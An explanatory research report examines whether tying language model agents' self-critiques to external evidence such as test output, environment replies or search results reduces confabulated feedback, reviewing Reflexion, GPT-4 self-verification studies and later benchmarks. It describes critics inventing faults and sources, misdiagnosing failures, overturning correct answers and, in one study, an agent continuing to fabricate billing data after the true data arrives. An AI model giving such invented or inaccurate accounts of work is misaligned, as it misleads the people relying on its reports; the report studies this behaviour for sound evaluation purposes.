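# Does grounding a language model agent's self-critique in external evidence reduce confabulated feedback?

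## What is a grounded self-critique, and how is confabulated feedback counted?

A language model agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools or acting in an environment, until it finishes a task or runs out of attempts. Developers often have agents criticise their own work before submitting it. The agent writes a draft, the same model (or a second copy of it) comments on the draft, and the agent revises it in response. These comments are a self-critique, and they may be false. For example, the model can report a bug that the program does not have, attribute a failure to something that did not contribute to it, or cite a paper that does not exist. False comments like these are confabulated feedback when the model states them without expressing doubt.

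A common remedy is to give the critic external evidence, which is information it did not generate, such as the output of a test, an error message, or a page from a search engine. In a grounded critique, the critic sees this evidence and ties its comments to it. An unaided critique relies only on the model's reasoning, and researchers often call the resulting correction "intrinsic". It is hard to measure whether the evidence makes invented criticism rarer, because a critique can look grounded without being true, and the work can improve even after a false critique.

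### The loop, run twice

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the early methods, compares the loop to medical treatment. The language model is the patient, a critic model is the doctor who diagnoses it, and a refiner model carries out the treatment. In the survey's notation, the language model turns a task *x* into an output *y*, the critic turns *x* and *y* into feedback *c*, and the refiner uses all three to produce a new output. One model can fill all three roles. The feedback may be a single bit, good or bad, or a page of prose.

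The survey classifies feedback by who or what produces it, so comments from a separately trained model count as external. For confabulation, what the feedback is based on matters more, and a second model that reads only the same draft adds no new evidence.

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The draft sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element, `sorted(xs)[-2]`. This is wrong because it doesn't remove duplicates. For the list 5, 5, 3, it returns 5 instead of 3.

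An unaided critic reads the code and wrongly claims that the function breaks on negative numbers because sorting puts them in the wrong order. The agent accepts the comment and sorts by absolute value. The function now fails on lists it used to handle, and the duplicates are still there.

If a test runs before the critique, its output shows that the function returned 5 instead of 3 for the input 5, 5, 3. The critic sees this output and writes that sorting keeps duplicates. The agent then removes them with `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, and the test passes.

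The test established that the draft was faulty and supplied an input that exposes the fault, but the critic still had to infer the cause. Another critic could look at the same line and write that it sorts the list from largest to smallest, so the second-to-last element is the wrong one to take. That diagnosis is wrong, but it fits the test output because the second-to-last element of the descending list 5, 5, 3 is also 5. The test also doesn't cover a list with only one distinct number, on which the revised function crashes.

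### What each kind of evidence can settle

Environment messages are the replies an agent gets to its actions. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a run from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, in which the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent takes a mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stands. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, and twice tries to use the lamp. Both times the reply is "Nothing happens."

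That message shows that the command had no effect, but not why. In its written reflection, the agent blames the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug. The log suggests a simpler cause, that the agent had walked away from the lamp. On the next attempt, the agent goes to desk 1, still picks up the mug first, then turns on the lamp and succeeds. The reflection did contain one true and useful detail, the lamp's location.

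Running code gives firmer evidence, but it exposes some errors better than others. Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, built agents that translate verbal descriptions of scheduling problems and puzzles into formal models for a solver. They note that compilers report syntax errors reliably and that language models repair them well. Errors of meaning, where the program runs but solves the wrong problem, are much harder to find without a trusted source for the correct answer. A unit test partly fills that role by giving the expected output for one input at a time. Shinn and colleagues list code that is difficult to test even this way, including parallel programs and functions that produce random output, call outside services, or depend on the hardware.

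Who wrote the test also matters. In the programming version of Reflexion, the agent writes its own tests, so the run is external evidence but the expected answer is the model's guess. Between 37% and 59% of the programs that failed these tests were correct, depending on the benchmark and the programming language. Such a failure can lead the critic to explain a fault that does not exist.

Researchers call a checker a sound verifier if its verdict on an answer is always correct. Song and Cohen's evaluation comes close to this for 100 problems, each with a reference model that they had vetted. A script translates the agent's solution into the reference model's variables, adds those values as constraints, and has a solver determine whether the model can still be satisfied. If it can, the solution obeys every rule in the reference model. For optimisation problems, the solver then searches for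 a strictly better value than the one the agent reported. The verdict is only as reliable as the reference model. The script checks only the solution, not the formal model that the agent wrote, so it cannot locate a mistake in that model.

Song and Cohen's working system has no vetted references like those in benchmarks, so they have agents write checkers from the problem description. Because these checkers can be wrong, the agent being criticized may reject their feedback and keep its model.

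Retrieved documents can show whether a source exists and whether it contains a given statement, but not whether the source is right. Failing to find a claim in five search results is also only weak evidence that the claim is false. A critic that treats this as a refutation has invented a fault, even though it consulted real documents.

### Reflexion as published, and LangChain's version

Reflexion is the best-known design for an agent that learns from criticism of its own failures. An actor attempts the task, leaving a record of its actions and the environment's responses, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a self-reflection model reads the record, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do next time. The reflection is stored in a memory, which is included in the actor's prompt when the task restarts. This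 repeats until an attempt passes or the trials run out. The model's weights never change, so the agent keeps what it learns only in the stored text. Shinn and colleagues usually keep only the last one to three reflections because prompt length is limited.

The evaluator varies with the task. For factual questions, it compares the agent's answer with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. In the household simulation, a hand-written rule triggers a reflection when the agent gets the same response to the same action for more than three cycles, or takes more than 30 actions. In another variant, a language model makes this judgment. For programming, the evaluator uses up to six unit tests per problem, written by the agent itself.

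None of these evaluators identifies the step that caused the failure. The self-reflection model has to do that, and Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard. Reflexion scored 91% on a set of Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. However, *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) later found runs in which the agent stored a false diagnosis and acted on it trial after trial.

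LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, popularised a rather different version. *Reflection Agents* (Gola, 2024), a tutorial on the company's blog, describes an agent that answers a question and proposes web searches in the same step. A tool runs the searches, and a "revisor" then uses the results to critique and rewrite the answer. The model must give citations and list what is missing from the answer and what is superfluous. The cycle stops after a fixed number of rounds, set to five in the sample code.

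Gola presents this as Reflexion, but it lacks much of the published design. No evaluator scores the answer, no attempt counts as a failure, and the task never restarts. The required citations and the two lists do not come from the 2023 Reflexion paper.

| | Reflexion as published | LangChain's version |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | test results, environment messages, right-or-wrong verdicts | web search results |
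| When the critic writes | after a failed attempt | in every round |
| Required form | free prose | citations, plus "missing" and "superfluous" lists |
| What follows | a new attempt from the start | a rewrite of the same answer |
| When it stops | when the evaluator passes the attempt or the trials run out | after a fixed number of rounds |

In LangChain's tutorial code, the model writes its first draft, a critique listing missing and superfluous points, and its first search queries in a single output. No search has run yet, so this first critique uses no external evidence. The model adds references later, when it revises the answer. These citations support sentences in the revised answer, but the model is not required to cite evidence for its criticism that the earlier answer lacked something.

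Gola claims that this design makes the reflections "more constructive" and steers the revision better. He also concedes that the plain loop, in which the critic has no outside information, may not produce a final result much better than the original. The post supports neither statement with a benchmark, a comparison of the agent with and without search, or a count of false criticisms. That is normal for a tutorial, but it leaves the claim as a hypothesis. Reflexion's published scores can't test it, because they come from an agent with different evidence and a different loop. A constructive comment can also be false. For example, "The answer should discuss cost" gives the agent something to do even if the answer already discusses cost.

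### Four errors, three of them confabulation

The sorting function illustrates each kind of error a critique can make. The complaint about negative numbers is an invented fault. If the critic also claims that the official Python documentation warns against sorting negative numbers, it has invented a source as well. The remark about descending order gives the wrong cause for a real failure. A critic that suggests a better variable name but doesn't mention the duplicates has missed a fault.

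A critic confabulates when it states an invented fault, an invented source or a wrong cause as fact. "This might fail on negative numbers, so test it" doesn't count, because it is worded as a guess. Missing a fault is an omission rather than confabulation, because what the critic did say may be entirely true. Dixit and colleagues borrow the word from the psychology of memory and use "memory confabulation" more narrowly, for false diagnoses that an agent stores and reuses across attempts. The wider sense used here also covers a false comment that the agent reads only once.

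Omissions need a separate count because a critic can reduce inventions by omitting more, or reduce omissions by inventing more. For example, a critic that reports nothing never confabulates but misses every real fault. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study of models that review code, found that longer critiques tended to cover more of the real problems but were also more likely to contain hallucinations and nitpicks. The human annotators for *CriticEval* (2024) also listed missed errors separately from inaccurate criticism among 12 failure modes, and both were usually associated with lower quality ratings.

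Wrong causes are the easiest of these errors to overlook because the critic's verdict on the draft is correct and the failing test confirms it, even though the explanation is false.

### Precision, false alarms and the number of faulty drafts

Critique precision is the share of reported faults that are real. A false alarm is a reported fault that the work does not have, and the false alarm rate is the share of fault-free drafts in which the critic reports a fault. The two measures need not add up to 100%, because precision is a share of reported faults and the false alarm rate is a share of fault-free drafts.

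Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are faulty, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty drafts and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 16 drafts correctly and 8 wrongly, so a third of its flags are false even though its false alarm rate is only 10%. If only 5 of the 100 drafts were faulty, the same critic, with the same error rates, would flag 4 correctly and an average of 9.5 wrongly, so about 70% of its flags would be false.

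| Faulty drafts in 100 | True accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 70% |

If *p* is the share of drafts that are faulty, *r* the share of those that the critic catches, and *a* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

When 11% of drafts are faulty, half of this critic's accusations are false. That share rises as the agent's drafts improve, so precision measured on a benchmark full of wrong answers will overstate the precision of a critic that mostly reads good drafts.

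*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports separate rates for wrong and right answers. Models that checked their own reasoning flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and left 74.9% of right ones alone, a false alarm rate of about 25%. At those rates, in a batch of 100 answers with 20 wrong, 57% of the flagged answers would be correct. The false alarm rate rose over successive rounds, as the models became worse at recognising the correct answers still being checked.

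The formula also shows how a test can raise precision without improving any critique. In Reflexion, the agent writes a reflection only after the evaluator marks an attempt as failed. If the evaluator is perfectly reliable, every draft that reaches the critic is faulty, so *p* equals 1 and even a poor critic can't falsely accuse a sound draft, though it can still name the wrong cause of a failure. To test whether evidence improves the critique itself, as opposed to filtering the drafts, an experimenter has to have the grounded critic and the unaided critic comment on the same drafts.

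Published figures also differ in what they count as one item. *CriticBench* (2024) counts whole answers and defines precision as the share of answers a critic calls wrong that are actually wrong. The descending-order diagnosis would count as a success under this definition, because the draft was faulty. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) breaks each critique into small statements and has a language model judge whether each one is factual, so precision is the share of statements judged factual. This method can expose a wrong cause, but it depends on another model's judgement, and a critic can raise its score by adding true but trivial statements.

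Counting confabulated feedback also requires knowing which reported faults are real. *CR-Bench* (2026), a test of automated code reviewers on changes to real software projects, gives one reviewer, GPT-5.2 in a single pass, a precision of 3.56% and a "usefulness" of 83.63%, but neither figure is the share of reported faults that are real. Precision counts only comments that identify the labelled defect. In the benchmark's second version, each change has one labelled defect and may contain others that nobody has labelled (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026, *CR-Bench-v2*). A reviewer that found seven different real faults in such a change would score one in seven. Usefulness also credits suggestions about style and performance that report no fault.

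Human judgement only partly closes that gap, because experts disagree. When Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers label 60 of the review comments, agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Three language models that judged the same comments mostly agreed on which reviewers were better, but gave them different absolute scores. Comparing reviewers under one judge is therefore safer than relying on any single percentage. Planting a known bug in the code, as the contractors for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* did, shows whether the critic missed that bug, but doesn't by itself show that the critic's other complaints are false.

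### Why task accuracy is not enough

Counting confabulated feedback is laborious, so many experiments instead measure how many tasks the agent gets right after revising. But a second attempt can succeed by luck. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) therefore compares self-repair in small code models with blind resampling, in which the model uses an equal budget for fresh attempts and sees neither its earlier program nor any feedback on it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) replaces the model's written hint with a bare notice that the last answer was incorrect. Even that notice carries information. On a yes-or-no question, it reveals the correct answer, so a critic that followed it with nonsense would still appear to have helped.

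*Form, Not Content?* (2026) compares real feedback with a placebo, a prompt that has the same layout but whose error information is blanked out or comes from a different task. If the agent improves as much with the placebo, the content of the feedback did not cause the gain. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compares feedback that a model wrote for itself with revising without any feedback message. After ten attempts, the self-written feedback had changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +8.7 points relative to that baseline, depending on the environment.

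Controls like these can show whether the content of the feedback mattered, but not whether it was true. The agent with the mug succeeded after a reflection that misdiagnosed its failure, and an agent that cannot write the repair will fail even after an accurate one. Answer accuracy also combines the answers that self-checking fixes with those it spoils. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, self-checking corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. At those rates, accuracy rises by about three and a half percentage points if 50 of 100 answers are wrong at first, but falls by about one point if only 20 are, even though the critic confabulates no more than before.

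## How often do models invent faults when they check their work unaided?

In experiments, models checking their own work unaided have rejected between 0% and 97% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the task. The highest rates come from formal puzzles, where a short program can determine whether each reported fault is real.

### GPT-4 as author and critic

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) is the fullest study of this kind. It tested GPT-4, a leading model at the time, on puzzles and planning problems. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver gives every vertex (point) of a network a colour so that no edge (line) joins two vertices of the same colour. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time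 into a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of problem with unrelated names for the actions and conditions.

Each set had 100 problems. GPT-4 generated an answer, and a separate prompt then had GPT-4 check whether it was right. If the answer failed the check, GPT-4's criticism went into the next prompt along with the whole history of earlier attempts. The loop ended when an answer passed the check or after 15 rounds.

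In a second arm, the critic's replacement was a sound verifier, a program that evaluated the expression, checked every edge, or simulated the plan. Sometimes it reported only that the answer was wrong, and sometimes it also named the first error or listed every error. In the last arm, GPT-4 answered the original prompt up to 15 or 25 times with no feedback or history, and the verifier accepted a correct answer if one appeared.

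| Problems solved, of 100 | Single attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Verifier says only "wrong" | Verifier names first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique reduced GPT-4's score on graph colouring to nearly zero but raised it on Blocksworld. The drops on Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld are too small to support much of a conclusion from 100 problems.

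To find out why, Stechly and colleagues gave the critic larger sets of right and wrong answers to judge. It rejected 15.5% of the correct Blocksworld plans, 20.7% of the correct Game of 24 expressions, 95.8% (113 of 118) of the correct graph colourings and 97.1% (100 of 103) of the correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. These rejections are false alarms as this report uses the term, though Stechly and colleagues call them false negatives. The rate was lowest on Blocksworld, the only task on which self-critique helped.

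On the two worst tasks, GPT-4 rejected 470 of the 500 colourings and 495 of the 500 Mystery Blocksworld plans, so its verdicts did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Asking it to reason step by step before giving a verdict cut false alarms on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, to 4.3%, and the self-critique loop then solved 32 problems instead of 3. On graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of the correct answers even with this prompt, and the loop solved none of the problems.

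### What the critic claimed to see

A critic can give the wrong verdict, and it can also invent the faults it reports. Stechly and colleagues compared GPT-4's criticisms of 500 proposed colourings with the actual graphs. GPT-4 typically invented an edge between two vertices that did share a colour. Less often, it picked a real edge and misstated the colours at its ends.

| Colourings judged (100 of each) | Critiques with an invented edge | Critiques with a misstated colour | Critiques with no invention |
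|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72 | 29 | 2 |
| Correct except for one recoloured vertex | 52 | 24 | 24 |
| Too many colours | 65 | 18 | 10 |
| Random | 26 | 10 | 66 |
| GPT-4's own | 41 | 26 | 27 |
| All 500 | 256 | 107 | 129 |

Some critiques contained more than one kind of error, so the rows don't add up to 100. About three-quarters of the 500 critiques contained at least one invention, and 129 contained none. The random colourings had the best results because they averaged about seven real conflicts each, so even a guess had a fair chance of landing on one.

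One of the paper's transcripts shows both kinds of invention on a single graph with 14 vertices, 17 edges and three permitted colours. In GPT-4's first attempt, vertices 0 to 4 had colour 1, vertices 5 to 8 and 12 had colour 2, and vertices 9, 10, 11 and 13 had colour 3. The critic reported two conflicts, between vertices 0 and 3 and between vertices 9 and 11.

| Pair | Same colour? | Edge in the graph? | Critic's report | Kind of error |
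|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | yes | no | conflict | invented fault |
| 9 and 11 | yes | yes | conflict | none |
| 10 and 13 | yes | yes | not mentioned | missed fault |
| 11 and 13 | yes | yes | not mentioned | missed fault |

The first complaint is false because the graph joins vertex 0 only to vertices 7, 8, 9 and 11. Half of the faults the critic reported were real, and it missed two of the three real faults in the colouring. Its verdict that the colouring was wrong was still correct.

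By the eighth attempt, the colouring had two real conflicts, between vertices 0 and 9 and between vertices 5 and 11. The critic mentioned neither and instead claimed that vertices 11 and 13 both had colour 3, although vertex 13 had colour 1. GPT-4 then recoloured only vertices 11 and 13, and the number of conflicts rose from two to five.

A different failure appeared in planning, where GPT-4 often rejected bad plans but gave the wrong reason. Given 100 Blocksworld plans containing a step that could not be carried out, it rejected 70 but correctly identified the first impossible action and its unmet conditions in only 8. It rejected all 100 random plans but explained only 2 of them correctly.

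### Trying again without an explanation

The study also tested how much the content of the feedback matters. With a sound verifier, GPT-4 solved 38 colouring problems when told only that it was wrong, 37 when told the first error, and 34 when told every error. It solved 40 when given 15 fresh attempts and no feedback. On Game of 24, fresh attempts produced about 70% of the gain from the most informative feedback, and 25 attempts did slightly better than that feedback. Most of the improvement therefore came from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a right one.

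Blocksworld is an exception that the paper's summary of "very little difference" omits. Naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87, well above the 72 that GPT-4 reached with 25 fresh attempts, possibly because a plan is a sequence and a model told which action fails can keep the steps before it. In graph colouring, recolouring a vertex to fix one edge can break several others, as happened when GPT-4 recoloured vertices 11 and 13.

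An earlier study, which covered only graph colouring, gives the most direct evidence that false feedback need not limit the score. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) found that GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of 100 self-critique runs. In 39 of those runs, its critic failed to recognise the correct colouring and invented conflicts instead. In the other, the correct colouring came after the last critique, and only that run counted as solved.

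If a sound verifier had stopped each run at the first correct colouring while GPT-4 still wrote the feedback, the score would have been 40%, about the same as GPT-4 achieved with accurate feedback from the verifier. A higher score after a grounded critique would therefore not be evidence, on this task, that the critique was true, because false critiques lead to about the same score when an external verifier decides when to stop.

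### Right answers changed to wrong ones

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) first drew wide attention to doubts about unaided self-correction. Earlier papers, including Reflexion, had reported gains on reasoning questions. Huang and colleagues pointed out that those experiments used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so a false critique could never change a right answer. They repeated the tests with and without this safeguard.

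The difference was largest for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test. With the protection, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction and was 41.8% after two. The net loss of 34 points after two rounds means that at least 34 of every 100 questions, or about 45% of those first answered correctly, went from right to wrong. The true figure is higher if the model also corrected some wrong answers.

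Other losses were much smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89% on a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

The first version of the paper also had a control that resembles the fresh attempts in the GPT-4 study. Huang and colleagues calculated how well random guessing would do on CommonSenseQA if, like self-correction, it stopped once the answer was correct. Two guesses among the four remaining options fix half of the wrong answers on average. GPT-3.5 would then reach 87.9%, close to its 89.7% with self-correction, and GPT-4 would reach 91.0%, above its 85.5% with self-correction.

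Even a successful correction can rest on a false critique, as one of the paper's examples shows. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 people, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, so it accounted for the absences twice and answered $18. When asked to find problems with its answer, it said it had been wrong to state that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, although the question says exactly that. It then gave the right answer, $24. Huang and colleagues present this as a successful self-correction, which it is when judged by the accuracy of the final answer.

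### Newer models

More recent measurements show smaller losses. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) had five models review and revise their answers to college-level materials science questions. None of the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, writes out long reasoning before answering. Self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. Roughly one in ten initially correct answers became wrong.

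Zhang and colleagues traced 69.6% of the changes from right to wrong, or about 238 cases, to the model criticising a correct answer for a problem it did not have, and another 5.4% to invented constraints. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones. False alarms would be expected to do more harm on easy questions, because more of the initial answers are correct.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, check their work along the way, and most of these checks find no error. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) sorted rechecks by whether they found an error, using GPT-5 to label those of one model, Qwen3-8B. Between 85% and 95% confirmed the earlier step, so at most 5% to 15% could have invented a fault. Some of the confirmations may have missed real faults, however, and the percentage doesn't separate these from correct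 confirmations.

Two other studies suggest that missed faults are now the larger problem for some models. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B judged its own flawed solutions to riddles and flagged the flaw in only 17.3% of trials. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to check its own answers accepted all 385 of its correct solutions to a set of maths problems, but also 100 of its 115 wrong ones. The 8B version rejected 135 of its 205 wrong answers, but also 29 of its 295 correct ones. On a harder competition, it rejected all 30 of its answers, including the only correct one.

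GPT-4 rejected almost every colouring, so this is a shift from inventing faults towards overlooking them. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and training can push a critic in either direction. Models also still raise false alarms, at a rate of about 25% in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*.

Reasoning models have also made the error that GPT-4 made. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several newer models on graph colouring. All of them sometimes invented edges that were not in the prompt, and some then declared a colourable graph impossible to colour. However, they did this while solving the problem, and the study doesn't give a rate for critiques.

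*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) concludes that reasoning models gain only slightly from an added round of self-correction because they already correct themselves internally. That explanation may be right, but the paper's main example, DeepSeek-V3, is weak evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues class DeepSeek-V3 as a non-reasoning model, and its score fell by about four points with self-correction in their test. None of these studies counts invented faults critique by critique on a reasoning model, as Stechly and colleagues did for GPT-4. The models named in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier.

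### Repeated reflection and the Mirror Loop

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to improve their previous answer ten times in a row. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Half ran unaided. In the other half, the model received the result of one outside check, such as a calculation or a factual lookup, at the third step and then continued unaided.

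The main measure was edit distance, or how much of the text changed from one answer to the next. In the unaided runs, it fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two steps to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. It fell by 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini. In the runs with a check, it rose by 28% after the check, from 0.148 to 0.190.

DeVilling interprets this as a structural limit, arguing that without new evidence a model can only rephrase what it already has. Edit distance can't establish that, because it measures how much the text changes, not whether it is true. A model should stop changing an answer once it is correct, and a critic that keeps inventing faults could keep the text changing indefinitely. The rebound is also hard to interpret, since any new material in the prompt, true or false, gives the model something to write about.

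Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly in the unaided runs, so the rewriting did not correct errors overall. This does not hold for every task, though. Working through a problem again can expose a mistake without new information, and GPT-4 went from 40 to 55 solved problems on Blocksworld by criticising itself.

In a post about the experiment, *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, DeVilling announced a companion study, *Recursive Confabulation*, on conversations in which a model treats its own earlier fabrication as evidence. According to the post, some prompts that ask for reasoning make this worse, and grounding helps some models more than others. The post gives no figures for either effect.

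*MM-Snowball* (2026) describes similar behaviour in conversations about an image. One question assumes the presence of an object the image doesn't contain, and later questions refer to that object as "it" or "they". Models tend to stay consistent with the conversation rather than the picture. In a paper quoted in Big Medium's *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville also report that models build on their own incorrect earlier outputs and fail to recover.

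Grounding may fail if the evidence arrives too late. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) tested this by inserting the true billing data into an agent's context at different points in a conversation. The agent used the data if it had not yet fabricated anything, but after three turns of fabrication it ignored the data and kept inventing. The pattern held in all six trials, which is too few to establish a threshold.

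### Why a critic invents faults

One proposed cause of invented faults is the request for criticism. In the gift-bag example, GPT-3.5 received the prompt "Find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are problems. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model's first answer is already its best response to the question, and that adding a request for criticism leads the model away from that answer.

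Their tests of other wordings support this only in part. When they told GPT-4-Turbo that its answer might be either correct or incorrect, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 84% to 81.5% after one round. A prompt that asked it to decide whether the answer was correct and, if not, to find the problems lowered accuracy to 74.5%. The wording mattered, but no version raised accuracy above that of the first answer. The model also mattered, since an earlier release of GPT-3.5 almost always judged its first response correct, even with a prompt that led the later release to abandon many right answers.

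The GPT-4 study gives a stronger reason to doubt that leading questions are the whole cause. Its colouring prompt specified the exact reply for a correct colouring, but GPT-4 still rejected nearly all the correct ones. Even so, asking a model to check something may distort what it reports. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to evaluate random arithmetic expressions, it got 60.3% right. When they also gave it the target of 24 and asked whether the expression met it, it got 48.8% of the values right.

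A second proposed cause is that the critic has the same gaps in knowledge as the author. Zhang and colleagues observe that checking a solution in materials science takes nearly as much expertise as producing one. When their models failed to fix a wrong answer, they repeated it 56% of the time. QwQ 32B's results on riddles also fit this explanation. It flagged flawed reasoning in 44.1% of trials when the reasoning came from another model, and in 17.3% when the reasoning was its own.

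However, knowledge gaps shared by a critic and the answer's author explain missed faults better than invented ones. A critic with the author's misconception should agree with the author, so to reject a correct answer it must make an error that the author did not. In graph colouring, it can make such an error without lacking any knowledge, because the prompt lists every edge and GPT-4 misread that list.

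Many designers of self-critique loops assumed that models would rarely invent faults, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, a program can check a graph colouring in one pass over the edges, while finding one may take a long search. Stechly and colleagues argue that this comparison has little bearing on a language model if the model answers by recalling similar text instead of carrying out the check. Their planning results are consistent with that view. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the names used in ordinary Blocksworld but keeps the same logic, yet GPT-4's false alarm rate was 97% in the disguised version and 15% in the ordinary one.

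## Do test results and environment messages keep an agent from misdiagnosing its own failures?

Agents often name the wrong cause of a failure even when the prompt includes the test output or environment messages. Picking out the relevant message for them may help, but the experiment with the largest reported effect also changed several other things.

That experiment comes from *Honest Lying*, in which Dixit and colleagues studied Reflexion agents that kept storing the same lesson after each failure. These agents already had evidence, because the record they reflect on in ALFWorld includes the task and every reply from the environment. The experiment therefore compares ways of presenting the same evidence and doesn't include a critic that has none.

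### Reflections about the wrong object

Dixit and colleagues began with existing logs of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, attempting 134 household tasks up to 15 times each. The agent wrote at least one reflection on 50 of the tasks. To find memories that had stopped changing, they computed a Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR), the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. For the reflections *r*₀, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ on one task,

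RRR = (number of *r*ᵢ with *i* ≥ 1 such that sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some *j* < *i*) / *n*.

Here sim is a standard measure of how closely two texts match, from 0 to 1. If an agent writes 14 reflections and 10 of the last 13 nearly copy earlier ones, its RRR is 10/13, or 0.77. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" when its RRR is at least 0.5, and found 16 among the 50. An agent that writes few reflections reaches this threshold easily. On one of the 16 tasks, the agent wrote only two, so a single near-copy was enough.

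An agent can repeat a correct lesson, so repetition alone does not show error. Dixit and colleagues used a second measure for error, which counts a reflection as confabulated if it does not mention the task's target object. None of the 121 reflections on the 16 tasks mentioned the target object.

In the most striking case from Dixit and colleagues, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of the agent's reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. They report that the agent took up this false task after its first attempt and pursued it for 14 trials, although the environment restated the real task at the start of each one. On some other tasks, the agent kept the right destination but substituted a different object.

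Checking whether a reflection names the object is simple and needs no judge, but it is a rough test of whether the diagnosis is true. In the Reflexion run with the mug and the desk lamp, the agent wrongly blamed the order of its search, yet its reflection would pass because it mentions the mug. A reflection that said "I tried to use the lamp after walking away from it" would be accurate but would count as confabulated because it leaves out the mug. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a reflection can name the right object and still misdiagnose the failure, but they treat leaving the object out as proof of confabulation.

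### Listing the failures for the agent

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks with a limit of 10 trials. In the main condition, a short program searched the record of each failed attempt for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for identical actions repeated in a loop. It added each of these to the reflection prompt with the environment's response. For example, one entry might be that the agent tried to put mug 1 in coffee machine 1 and nothing happened. The model then had to explain each failure in one sentence and write a new plan.

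In a second condition, the model did the search itself. It had to quote a failed action with the environment's response, give the root cause in one sentence, and write a plan that named exact objects. In a third, the experimenters wiped the agent's memory before every trial. They also ran ordinary Reflexion with a newer model, gpt-4o-mini.

| Condition | Reflections naming the object | Average RRR | Tasks solved, of 16 |
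|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs, gpt-3.5-turbo | 0 of 121 | 0.64 | 0, as the paper counts them |
| No memory | none written | none | 2 |
| Model quotes a failed step | not reported | not reported | 2 |
| Program lists the failures | 134 of 156 (86%) | 0.10 | 3 |
| Ordinary Reflexion, gpt-4o-mini | 142 of 142 | 0.53 | 2 |

The extra task solved with the program's help was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the original logs, the agent followed a search route from a different room layout and tried to use an object without going to it. When the prompt listed the failed action, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded at trial 4. A difference of one task in 16, with one run per condition, could easily be luck.

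The agent that had to quote a step in its reflections solved the same two tasks as the agent with no memory, and just as quickly. Since the agent with no memory had no reflections, this result shows at most that reflections did no harm on those tasks, although Dixit and colleagues conclude that quoting a step prevented confabulation there. Of the four conditions, this one is the closest to requiring a citation, but the paper does not report how often its reflections named the right object.

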